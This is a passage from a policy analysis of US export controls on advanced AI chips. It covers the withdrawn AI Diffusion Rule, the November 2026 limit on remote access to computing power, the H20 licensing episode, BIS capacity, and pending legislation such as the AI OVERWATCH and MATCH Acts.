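3. Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau: BIS kept its existing presumption of denial.

The middle tier had several limits, which worked side by side.

- Each country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval of licences until sales reached that level and then refuse them. A government that gave Washington security assurances could get up to double.
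- Data-centre companies that met strict security conditions could apply for an allocation of their own in each country where they operated. It did not count towards the country's.
- Any single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, if the exporter notified BIS.

The company allocations followed a published schedule.

| Period | Allocation per company and country (TPP) | In H100s |
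|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The schedule raised the allocation by 316.5 million TPP a quarter until early 2026 and by 791.25 million a quarter after that. BIS forecast the size of the clusters that would train the most advanced models and set the allocations "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind". The schedule was in effect a threshold for whole clusters, based on the forecast frontier and fixed three years ahead. The allocation rose eightfold in two years, so BIS expected the largest clusters to grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The first year's figures look reasonable in hindsight, since xAI's Colossus held 200,000 chips by April 2025, while the allocation for the end of that year was about 100,000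 H100s. BIS set nothing beyond 2027 and planned to decide later allocations in yearly reviews with the State, Energy and Defense departments.

The rule limited where large operators from the partner countries and the United States could put their AI computing power if they wanted a single authorisation to build data centres around the world. They could put at most 25% of it outside the first tier and at most 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

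BIS built a moving threshold into another part of the rule, which controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. That control did not cover models less capable than the best model with published weights. As open models improved, older closed models would have become exempt without a new rule.

### Objections and withdrawal

SIA (2025), the trade association of the American chip industry, called the rule "poorly calibrated" and objected to country quotas on mainstream products, including consumer ones, regardless of how buyers used them. SIA overstated the point about consumer products, since BIS had extended the licence exception for gaming cards to most of the world. Its criticism was stronger for older chips. The rule relied on the 4,800 threshold from 2022, so even an A100, then nearly five years old, would have used up part of a country's allocation.

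Some allies objected to where they were placed. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* noted that Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal, all NATO members, were missing from the first tier. CSIS expected Malaysia to lose most. Analysts had projected that Malaysia's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, much of it for foreign customers. Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment there would probably have exceeded the 7% limit. CSIS also feared that middle-tier countries would develop independent AI industries, or turn to open models to escape the control on weights, which would help China, the leading publisher of such models.

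Defenders could reply that the limits affected little business, because more than three-quarters of AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and the partner countries. Some Middle Eastern and Central Asian countries gained, since their buyers had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip. CSIS answered that governments resent being forbidden to try to lead, even where they had little chance of succeeding. That seems right about how they would react, but it is little help in judging whether the caps would have reduced smuggling.

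In May 2025, when most of the rule's requirements were due to start, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and allied governments at the time, and a promised replacement that BIS never fully outlined. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, leaving exporters unsure which parts still applied. BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The rescission removed the tiers, the allocations and the control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for companies that manufacture them.

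### The November 2026 limit on remote access

The rule that replaced it sets a fixed limit and is narrower. A company needs a licence to supply 3A090 chips, or computers containing them, to any data centre in the world if it knows that the data centre will give companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The limit also covers indirect access, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the example of a customer elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

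A limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. Three full racks of 72 B300s each would just exceed it, as would one or two racks of Rubin chips, depending on which TPP figure is right. Three racks drawing 130 kilowatts each, the density that CSIS gives for Malaysia's newest sites, would use about 0.4 megawatts. CSIS cites a projection from early 2025 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would be leasing 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity by 2027. Even if AI chips used only half of that, it would be enough power for about 800 times the limit.

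ByteDance may not need a licence for all of this computing power. The rule exempts computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content, if someone files a report with BIS. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* notes that a system loses the exemption if it generates new content or includes a model that can.

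The limit is low but still allows serious training. DeepSeek used about 3 million H800 chip-hours to train V3. The same work would take roughly five and a half months on 760 H100s if the smaller cluster were equally efficient, which is slow for a company racing its competitors.

Operators can't get around the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings, because BIS adds up "linked data centres", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Unlinked sites count separately, and the limit applies to the data centre, so one Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without taking any of them over 12 million. It could not easily train one large model that way, but it could run ten smaller projects or serve users from each site.

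It is less clear how the limit applies when several Chinese companies share a site. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to access by "companies", while Katten and National Law Review (2026) refer to a single company. Six tenants with 150 H100s each would exceed the limit if BIS adds all restricted customers together, but none would come close if BIS counts them separately. Morrison Foerster recommends that industry comment on the threshold and on how BIS calculates the total.

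### Existing customers and new countries

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre bought chips for permitted customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, the operator needs authorisation for the change of use. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't settle what happens to an operator that applies in time and gets no answer. BIS will judge applications case by case but has not said what factors it will weigh.

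The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil brings the number of countries under such controls from about 40 to about 45, according to Legal 500. BIS will consider how well each country's own export controls work and how much it cooperates on enforcement. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt, but exporters must file monthly reports giving the product, quantity and TPP for each transaction with them.

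National Law Review notes that the rule provides a way to designate further countries. BIS chose the first five for "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which is presumably the test for others. Under the rule, Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, and foreign companies involved could be added to the Entity List. Officials can adapt the rule by extending it to a new country without changing the 12 million figure. They can also relax a country's treatment, as BIS did in July 2026 when it gave most licence applications for the United Arab Emirates a presumption of approval.

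### Four years of open access

From October 2022 to November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they were no longer allowed to buy. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS acknowledged the problem in October 2023, and the government later addressed parts of it. The Diffusion Rule would have made buyers in partner countries promise not to give companies from outside the group enough rented capacity to train a 10²⁶-operation model, but BIS never enforced it. The remote-use condition on H200 licences, from January 2026, did not cover data centres elsewhere. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority that same month (Li, *US extends AI chip controls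 to cloud access*, 2026), but the bill was still not law in November.

BIS now disputes that remote access was ever fully open. According to Holland & Knight, the agency reads its older ban on supplying chips "for an entity" based in an embargoed country as covering chips for any data centre where such a company used more than half the computing power. It advises companies that broke the ban under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments "contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with BIS's own advice that computing services fell outside the rules.

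### Counting the total

Under the Diffusion Rule, licence applicants would have had to attach purchase orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have added up the total processing performance it licensed for each country, and it planned to publish the results on a dashboard. This would have tracked licensed exports well, but it would have been a poor count of the chips in a country because it left out chips that arrived before 2025, small orders and the company allocations. Thirty buyers ordering the maximum allowed without a licence could have brought in more in one year than the country allocation permitted in three. Three approved companies could together have installed almost a million H100 equivalents in 2027 in a country where the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had announced a cap of 50,000 advanced chips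 for everyone else.

Chips that their owners lost, scrapped, moved or resold stopped counting towards an allocation. This made sense for broken chips, but an owner who diverted chips to China and reported them as lost could have replaced them within the same allocation.

BIS also described the country allocation in two ways, as a ceiling on chips installed over the period to 2027 and as a sum of licences "in a given calendar year". CSIS reads it as a single allowance for the three years. If the limit applied annually, a country could have received up to three times as much.

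Under the November rule, the data centre operator has to do the counting. The operator knows how much capacity each customer rents, but finding out who the customers are is harder. A Chinese parent can own a tenant through several layers of companies, and BIS expects suppliers to look into control as well as ownership. Another weakness is that TPP measures how fast a customer can compute, but not for how long. The rule therefore treats a company that rents 700 H100s for a year the same as one that rents them for a month, although the first gets twelve times as much computation.

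A limit set as a share of computing power is only as reliable as the two totals used to calculate it. The Diffusion Rule's 7% limit would have been easy to check, because each operator knows how many chips it has. A share of national totals, as in the SCALE Act, depends on much less certain figures, such as estimates of smuggled chips.

### How the caps change as chips and training runs grow

The same TPP buys fewer chips in each generation.

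| Limit | TPP | H100s | B300s | Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 12 million | 760 | 214 | 60 to 120 |
| Small orders, per buyer and year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 480 | 135 to 270 |
| Country allocation to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 14,100 | 3,950 to 7,900 |
| Company allocation, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 90,400 | 25,300 to 50,600 |

The 14,100 B300s have the same peak arithmetic performance as 50,000 H100s, so the country would have kept the computing power it had while everyone else's grew. This qualifies CSIS's claim, based on a similar calculation, that the country allocation would have shrunk quickly. In the example at the start of this section, a fixed total falls to an eighth of its original share in three years, the period the allocation covered.

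As chips improve, a fixed cap in TPP allows fewer of them, which somewhat reduces the capacity for running models because memory bandwidth grows more slowly than TPP. For example, 14,100 B300s have the same TPP as 50,000 H100s but about a third less total memory bandwidth. A TPP cap therefore pushes buyers towards chips with a lot of memory and little arithmetic. The November rule counts only chips in category 3A090, which excludes the H20, so a data centre could rent any number of H20s to Chinese companies without reaching the 12 million threshold.

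A fixed limit on total computing power tightens relative to the frontier as chips improve, which is what defenders of fixed thresholds want when the limit applies to a rival. But the 12 million TPP limit also triggers paperwork, and it will catch smaller and smaller customers. At the 62% annual growth that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, it would equal about 31 of the best chips by 2029, less than half the number in one of today's racks. BIS would then be reviewing licences for tenants that nobody had in mind in 2026, much as the chip threshold came to cover gaming cards.

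Better training methods have the opposite effect. If developers learn to train a model as good as V3 with a third of the computation, a cluster at the limit could do it in under two months. A fixed limit would then allow more capable models each year, even as it allows fewer chips. BIS would have to lower the limit to hold capability steady, while suppliers would be asking it to raise the limit to avoid restricting small customers.

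A published schedule of limits can offset growth in the frontier only if its forecast is right. BIS's schedule stopped rising in 2027, so BIS would have had to set new numbers in its yearly reviews before then. A limit set as a share of a total needs no forecast, so it suits rules on where American companies put their own data centres. If a rival's limit were a share of the American total, the rival could double its computing power whenever the American total doubled.

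### Early effects and objections

It is too soon to measure the November rule's effects, because existing data centres have until mid-February to get licences. In the week before BIS issued the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The disclosures would help BIS check what operators tell it, if Malaysia shares the data.

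The main legal objection is that BIS may lack the authority for such a rule. WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to be regulating a service that foreign companies provide, when its powers cover goods, software and technology. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The rule's defenders can reply that BIS still licenses the chips and only attaches conditions to their use, as it has long done for military users. This defence is stronger for new shipments than for chips that operators bought years ago without such conditions.

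Other complaints concern the burden on companies. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for chip designers based in Israel. A separate part of the rule tightens the checks that chip factories must make on their customers, and Israeli companies can't use the simpler of its two routes to approval. Suppliers and cloud companies everywhere have to investigate who owns their customers. Katten stresses that data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips, so the burden falls mostly on those with Chinese customers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's stated aim of hindering the training of advanced models. But the limit counts every use except recommender systems, so the supplier of a Chinese company that rents a few racks abroad to run a customer-service chatbot needs the same licence as the supplier of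 one that trains a frontier model.

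## Who may change the rules, and how fast

BIS issued its November 2026 rule on remote access without waiting for Congress, where a bill on the same subject had passed only the House. The rule took effect three days after BIS announced it. Whatever a threshold is tied to, someone has to set it and correct it when it fails, and how soon they can correct it depends largely on the legal instrument they use.

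| Instrument | Who acts | Time needed | Whom they consult | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | BIS | days; binds on receipt | other departments, in private | April 2025: Nvidia needs a licence for the H20 |
| Interim final rule | BIS, with other departments and the White House | months to write, days to take effect | the public, mostly afterwards | November 2026: remote access, announced on the 16th, in force on the 19th |
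| Technical advisory committee | engineers advise, BIS decides | months | the members, mostly from industry | 2022 to 2023: the formula for TPP |
| Steps written in advance | BIS, once | none after the first rule | as for the first rule | January 2025: transistor limits that rise in 2027 and 2029 |
| Statute | Congress and the President | a year or more | committees, agencies, lobbyists | AI OVERWATCH Act: introduced December 2025, not yet law in early December 2026 |

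### Letters and interim rules

BIS's regulations already require a licence for exports that might end up in certain uses, such as a Chinese supercomputer or a military system. BIS can use an "is informed" letter to tell a company that a particular product carries that risk. An official can also give the notice orally, as long as a written one follows within two working days. On 26 August 2022 the government used such a notice to tell Nvidia that the A100 and H100 needed licences for China. The October rule, which applied the same limits to everyone, came six weeks later.

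A letter binds only the company that receives it. In April 2025 AMD also had to stop selling its MI308 in China without a licence, and it warned investors of charges of up to $800 million. Intel reportedly told Chinese customers that its chips would need a licence if they reached 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 of interconnect bandwidth, or 1,700 of both combined. BIS did not add these limits to category 3A090, so chip designers without a letter had to learn about them from press reports.

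Letters are also easy to withdraw. In late May 2025 BIS told the main suppliers of chip-design software, including Synopsys and Cadence, that they needed a licence to sell to China. It lifted the restriction about five weeks later, during trade talks with Beijing.

An interim final rule binds everyone and leaves a public record. BIS can issue one without first publishing a draft for comment because the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts it from the rulemaking sections of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act already exempted military and foreign affairs functions. Officials cite the risk that buyers would stockpile after seeing a draft. A draft would also show a foreign government which purchases worried Washington. ECRA does require BIS to invite comments before controlling "emerging and foundational technologies",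 but the main chip controls are based on other sections of the act.

The exemption also covers the sections that let courts set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary. A company can still argue that BIS has exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution, which is why WilmerHale questions BIS's authority to issue the remote-access rule rather than its reasoning for the 12 million limit. Because a lawsuit is unlikely, BIS has less need to justify each number.

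Changing the rules quickly also leads to mistakes. BIS had to publish corrections to its October 2023 revision in April 2024. An ordinary comment period would probably have caught such errors, but would also have given buyers months of warning.

### Advice and steps written in advance

The technical advisory committees bring in expertise that BIS lacks. Most members work for companies that make controlled goods, and they hold security clearances so that officials can discuss unpublished limits with them. The engineers who best understand how to design around a limit often work for the companies that would profit from doing so. BIS needs their help with definitions, as it did with TPP, but has more reason to be cautious about their advice on where to set the limit.

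The committees cannot make BIS act on their advice. More advice would have helped little with the H20, since SemiAnalysis had reported the chip's advantage at inference before the 2023 rule took effect.

If a rule includes a schedule of changes, regulators don't have to make a new decision each time. The January 2025 foundry rule schedules increases in the transistor limit below which factories need not presume that a chip is controlled. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises from 30 billion to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Nearly all leading AI accelerators use such memory, so the increases mainly help makers of chips for phones and laptops. For comparison, the H100, an AI accelerator, has 80 billion transistors.

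The limit rises from 30 to 40 billion transistors in four years, or about 7.5% a year. Phone chips have grown faster, with Apple's going from 11.8 billion transistors in 2020 to 19 billion in 2023, or about 17% a year. Chinese designers need the exemption most, and Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone chip that TSMC made in 2025, also has 19 billion. At Apple's rate, its successors would have about 26 billion in 2027 and 36 billion in 2029, both under the limit, and would pass 40 billion in 2030. The schedule therefore works for about five years, after which BIS will need to set a new limit.

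An error in this schedule would do little damage. A limit set too low means more paperwork for a legitimate designer, and one set somewhat too high lets China get a chip without the fast memory that large AI models need. A schedule for TPP would be riskier. At the 62% annual growth that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, chip performance rises 6.9-fold in four years, and at Epoch AI's 36% it rises 3.4-fold. BIS would have to choose one of these rates, and by the fourth year the limit could be off by a factor of two.

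### The H20 and the price of discretion

The H20 shows how much officials can change without rewriting a threshold.

- 9 April 2025: the government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence for China, and five days later that the requirement is indefinite.
- 15 April: Nvidia warns of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments. The charge it later recorded was $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some materials.
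- July: Nvidia announces that officials have promised to grant licences. It reportedly orders 300,000 more H20s from TSMC.
- August: Nvidia and AMD agree to give the government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. President Trump says he first asked for 20%.
- Later in August: after Chinese officials discourage purchases, Nvidia reportedly tells suppliers to stop work on the chip.

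Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

The 15% payment had a doubtful legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids fees for licence applications. When Nvidia reported its results in late August, the government still had not written the payment into a regulation. The later 25% charge on the H200 is an import tariff, which looks like a way around this problem.

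Critics of discretion argue that it invites lobbying and deters planning. If a few people can reverse a decision within days, a company has a strong reason to lobby them, as Nvidia's chief executive did. Chipmakers also have to order factory capacity months ahead, and Nvidia's April charge was mostly the cost of planning around a rule that officials then overrode. The July order carried the same risk, although this time Beijing disrupted the plan.

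Licences give officials just as much discretion, with less publicity. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November 2026. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped.

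CNAS calculated in January that the H200 rule could allow almost 900,000 chips, and officials approved nearly that many. They seem to have done so in under three months, since Triolo had found no approvals as of late February. McGuire thought no exporter could honestly meet the conditions, but officials evidently granted the approvals anyway. The public learned the figures half a year later, because a committee chairman chose to release them.

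Defenders of discretion reply that the drafters of a formula cannot foresee new chip designs. The A800 and the H20 complied with the limits in force at the time, and on Gupta and Reddie's reading the wafer-sized WSE-2 did too. They argue that someone must be able to restrict unforeseen chips, and that a letter is the quickest way to do it.

That reply is convincing about the power to tighten a rule but does little to justify the power to loosen one. An exporter who waits two months to export a new product loses some sales, while chips that have gone to China do not come back. A law could therefore let officials add restrictions at once but require them to give notice before removing any. The SCALE Act's update clause takes a similar approach by letting congressional committees block the removal of a metric but not an addition. That clause would probably not survive a legal challenge, because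 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law.

### What BIS can handle

BIS has roughly 600 employees. Congress gave it about $191 million a year for fiscal years 2023 to 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. In fiscal year 2023 it handled 37,943 licence applications for all kinds of goods, or about 150 each working day. They took an average of 38 days; Congress wants 30. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck, in what one official called the longest backlog in more than 30 years.

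Enforcement abroad is even more thinly staffed. According to CNAS, a single BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia in 2025, when the region was already a main route for smuggled chips.

Lack of money was not the only problem. Reuters blamed the backlog on turmoil at the agency. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times account of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Commerce agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and in late 2025 the case went to the Justice Department. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about a year later and after the affair had become public. The department says it followed proper procedure. Either way, the delay came after agents had identified the company.

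Staffing matters more for designs that need regular measurement. The SCALE Act would require officials to assess Chinese production every year, and the November 2026 rule requires them to check which tenants of foreign data centres have Chinese owners. Location tracking could take over part of the inspection work. The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports that Nvidia and others in an industry group had objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location software for government audits.

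### Limits in law: the AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would move some of these decisions into statute. Mast introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) on 18 December, ten days after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) followed in April, with sponsors including Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. In June, Mast offered an amendment to the defence bill that combines features of both bills (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

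| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Mast amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS may change the limits after | 18 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Majority vote of other departments' officials | required | required | required |
| Notice to Congress of a change | none | 30 days | 30 days |
| Bar on Blackwell-class chips | no | yes | yes |
| Notice to Congress of each licence | 30 days | 30 days, 60 in late summer | 30 days, 60 in late summer |
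| Blocking a licence by joint resolution | yes, with fast-track votes | no | yes |

All three versions define a "covered" chip, which needs a licence for export to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The definition includes everything in category 3A090 and repeats its tests for TPP and performance density. It also adds the three bandwidth limits that Intel reportedly gave its customers in 2025, which would write the terms of private letters into law. The H20 would be covered because its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second and the limit is 1,400. The SAFE Chips Act instead set its memory bandwidth limit at 4,100, just above the H20's bandwidth.

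The Senate bill and the amendment also define "restricted" chips, for which officials would have to refuse every licence. An older chip would be restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, the figure in BIS's January 2026 rule, or if its performance density is at least 21 and its TPP at least 1,600. The H200 falls below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a density of 19.4. Nvidia's B300, with a TPP of 56,000, would be restricted. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the limits would start at the ordinary 3A090 levels, including a TPP of 4,800.

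The date test addresses the argument that no formula can account for future designs. Nvidia can apply to sell the H200 to China, but if it released a new chip tomorrow with the same performance, it could not sell that chip there. A company could no longer design a new chip to fall just under the 21,000 limit.

The date test leaves one gap because the bar does not cover memory. A new chip with the H20's TPP of 2,368 and a similar density could have much faster memory and still qualify for a licence. Officials could refuse the licence.

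The bills delay changes by BIS, but the delay starts only when the Commerce Secretary sends Congress a strategy for competing with China in AI. None of the versions sets a deadline for the strategy. Officials would have to deny all licences for covered chips until 14 days after the Secretary sends it. The administration would therefore control when the delay starts, and could hurry the strategy to resume sales or take its time to keep the ban.

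At 62% annual growth, the best American chip would be 2.6 times as fast by the end of a 24-month delay. After the delay, Commerce could no longer move the limits on its own. A change would need a majority vote of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, in which officials from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy deal with disputed licence applications. The Senate version also requires that a change have no adverse effect on national security.

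Tightening the controls would remain easier than loosening them. BIS could still add chips to 3A090 at any time, making them covered, and the definition already includes products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to listed ones.

Congress would see each licence before BIS granted it, including the buyer, the quantity and a set of certifications. Under the House bill, officials must certify that the supply of the chip and its main components, such as high-bandwidth memory, is sufficient for all American demand. Officials could not honestly certify this while memory is scarce, so the clause works as a ban. The Senate wording requires only that a licence not harm American availability.

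Congress would find it hard to use its power under the House bill to block a licence. A joint resolution needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, and Congress would have to finish within 30 days. The President can take up to ten of those days, not counting Sundays, to decide on a veto. The bill takes its Senate procedure from the law on arms sales, under which Congress has never stopped a sale by joint resolution. It came closest in 2019, when President Trump vetoed three resolutions on sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and the Senate failed to override him.

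Advance notice may matter more than the vote, because members of Congress who know about a pending licence can question officials, delay other business or publish the details before any chips leave the country. If notice had been required in spring 2026, the committees would have known about the Tencent and Alibaba licences a month before Commerce approved them.

The extra work would fall on BIS, which already expected more applications because of the January rule. Each approval would need several certifications with supporting analysis, and a technical assessment of how the sale affects America's share of the world market in AI models, cloud services and chips.

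### The defence bill in December 2026

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so sponsors of smaller bills try to attach them to it. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that Mast's committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, but that the defence bill the full House passed in July had no comparable provisions. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, a vote to begin debate on the Senate's version failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, over military action in Iran and the size of the budget. That week, Banks announced that he had secured a place for the act in the Senate text.

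Two events in November changed the prospects for the chip provisions. Democrats won majorities in both houses and take control on 3 January 2027, and the controversy around Huang turned members of both parties against Nvidia. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, promised to work for the provisions. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the White House had added language on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act without endorsing the bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that leaders needed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to Eastland.

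As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text. Both houses still had to pass the package, and the President had to sign it. The three bills had already survived negotiations to reconcile the House and Senate versions, the stage at which, Eastland notes, the White House usually lobbies for final changes. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Trump will have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants its military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. He spoke before the news of Scott's approval, so his figure may now be too low.

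The main open point is the length of the Blackwell ban, which only the final text can settle. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which reprints the senator's July announcement, describes an extension of the President's own policy "for 18 months". Eastland gives at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe the version that circulated in November as a permanent ban. These accounts could all be true if the ban has no end date but BIS may redefine the restricted chips after 18 months. That would match the structure of the Senate bill, but with a shorter delay.

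Other points depend on the text as well.

- Existing licences. All three earlier versions would cancel them on the day the act became law. That would undo the approvals for nearly 880,000 chips, and the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would need new licences before they could go to mainland buyers.
- Congress's role. Banks's July summary mentions certifications to Congress but no vote to block a licence.
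- Remote access. If the act gives BIS clear power over rented computing, it would remove WilmerHale's main objection to the November rule.

If the package failed before 3 January, the bills would lapse and their sponsors would have to start again in the new Congress, with a Speaker who supports them.

### Allies and the slowest procedure

The oldest and slowest way to update export controls is through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members review common lists of dual-use goods and agree on changes once a year, in December. Every member must consent, and each government then writes the changes into its own law. China is not a member. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia, which is a member, has blocked most important new controls.

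The American thresholds for AI chips never went through Wassenaar. The foreign direct product rule let Washington restrict chips made in TSMC's factories without a common list, because the chips depend on American technology. Chipmaking machines are harder for Washington to control alone, since ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan make tools that Chinese factories cannot easily replace.

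Washington therefore turned to smaller groups of countries. After the October 2022 rule, it negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments, which agreed in January 2023 to restrict their own companies. Japan's controls took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. In September 2024, BIS added controls on quantum computers and on tools for making the newest kinds of transistor, and exempted countries that adopted matching controls. Like-minded governments can thus act together without Russia's vote, though each moves at its own pace and can adopt weaker controls than Washington wants.

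The MATCH Act would put a deadline on talks with allies. Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim and Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill in April, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026). Allies would have 150 days to show progress towards American standards. After that, Commerce would apply the restrictions to their companies through the foreign direct product rule.

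In the talks of 2022 and 2023, the governments reached an agreement about 110 days after the American rule. Japan's controls came into force 289 days after the rule and the Dutch ones after 329. These talks suggest that the 150-day deadline is realistic if "progress" means a political agreement, but both countries would have missed it if "progress" means binding controls. A window that opened in mid-December 2026 would close in mid-May 2027.

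FDD, a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls, wants cooperation first and unilateral measures only as a last resort. ASML has told investors that China will provide about 20% of its revenue this year, so the Dutch government has a lot to lose by agreeing to tighter controls. A credible threat of unilateral measures may lead it to negotiate sooner. But the threat also gives European and Japanese firms a reason to remove American parts from their machines, which would weaken the rule that makes the threat possible.

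Negotiators have already softened the bill's clause on servicing. The original would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The revised bill, Eastland reports, lets them do so with American permission. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, so a ban would have reduced Chinese production year by year. With a licence requirement, the effect depends on how often BIS approves the work.
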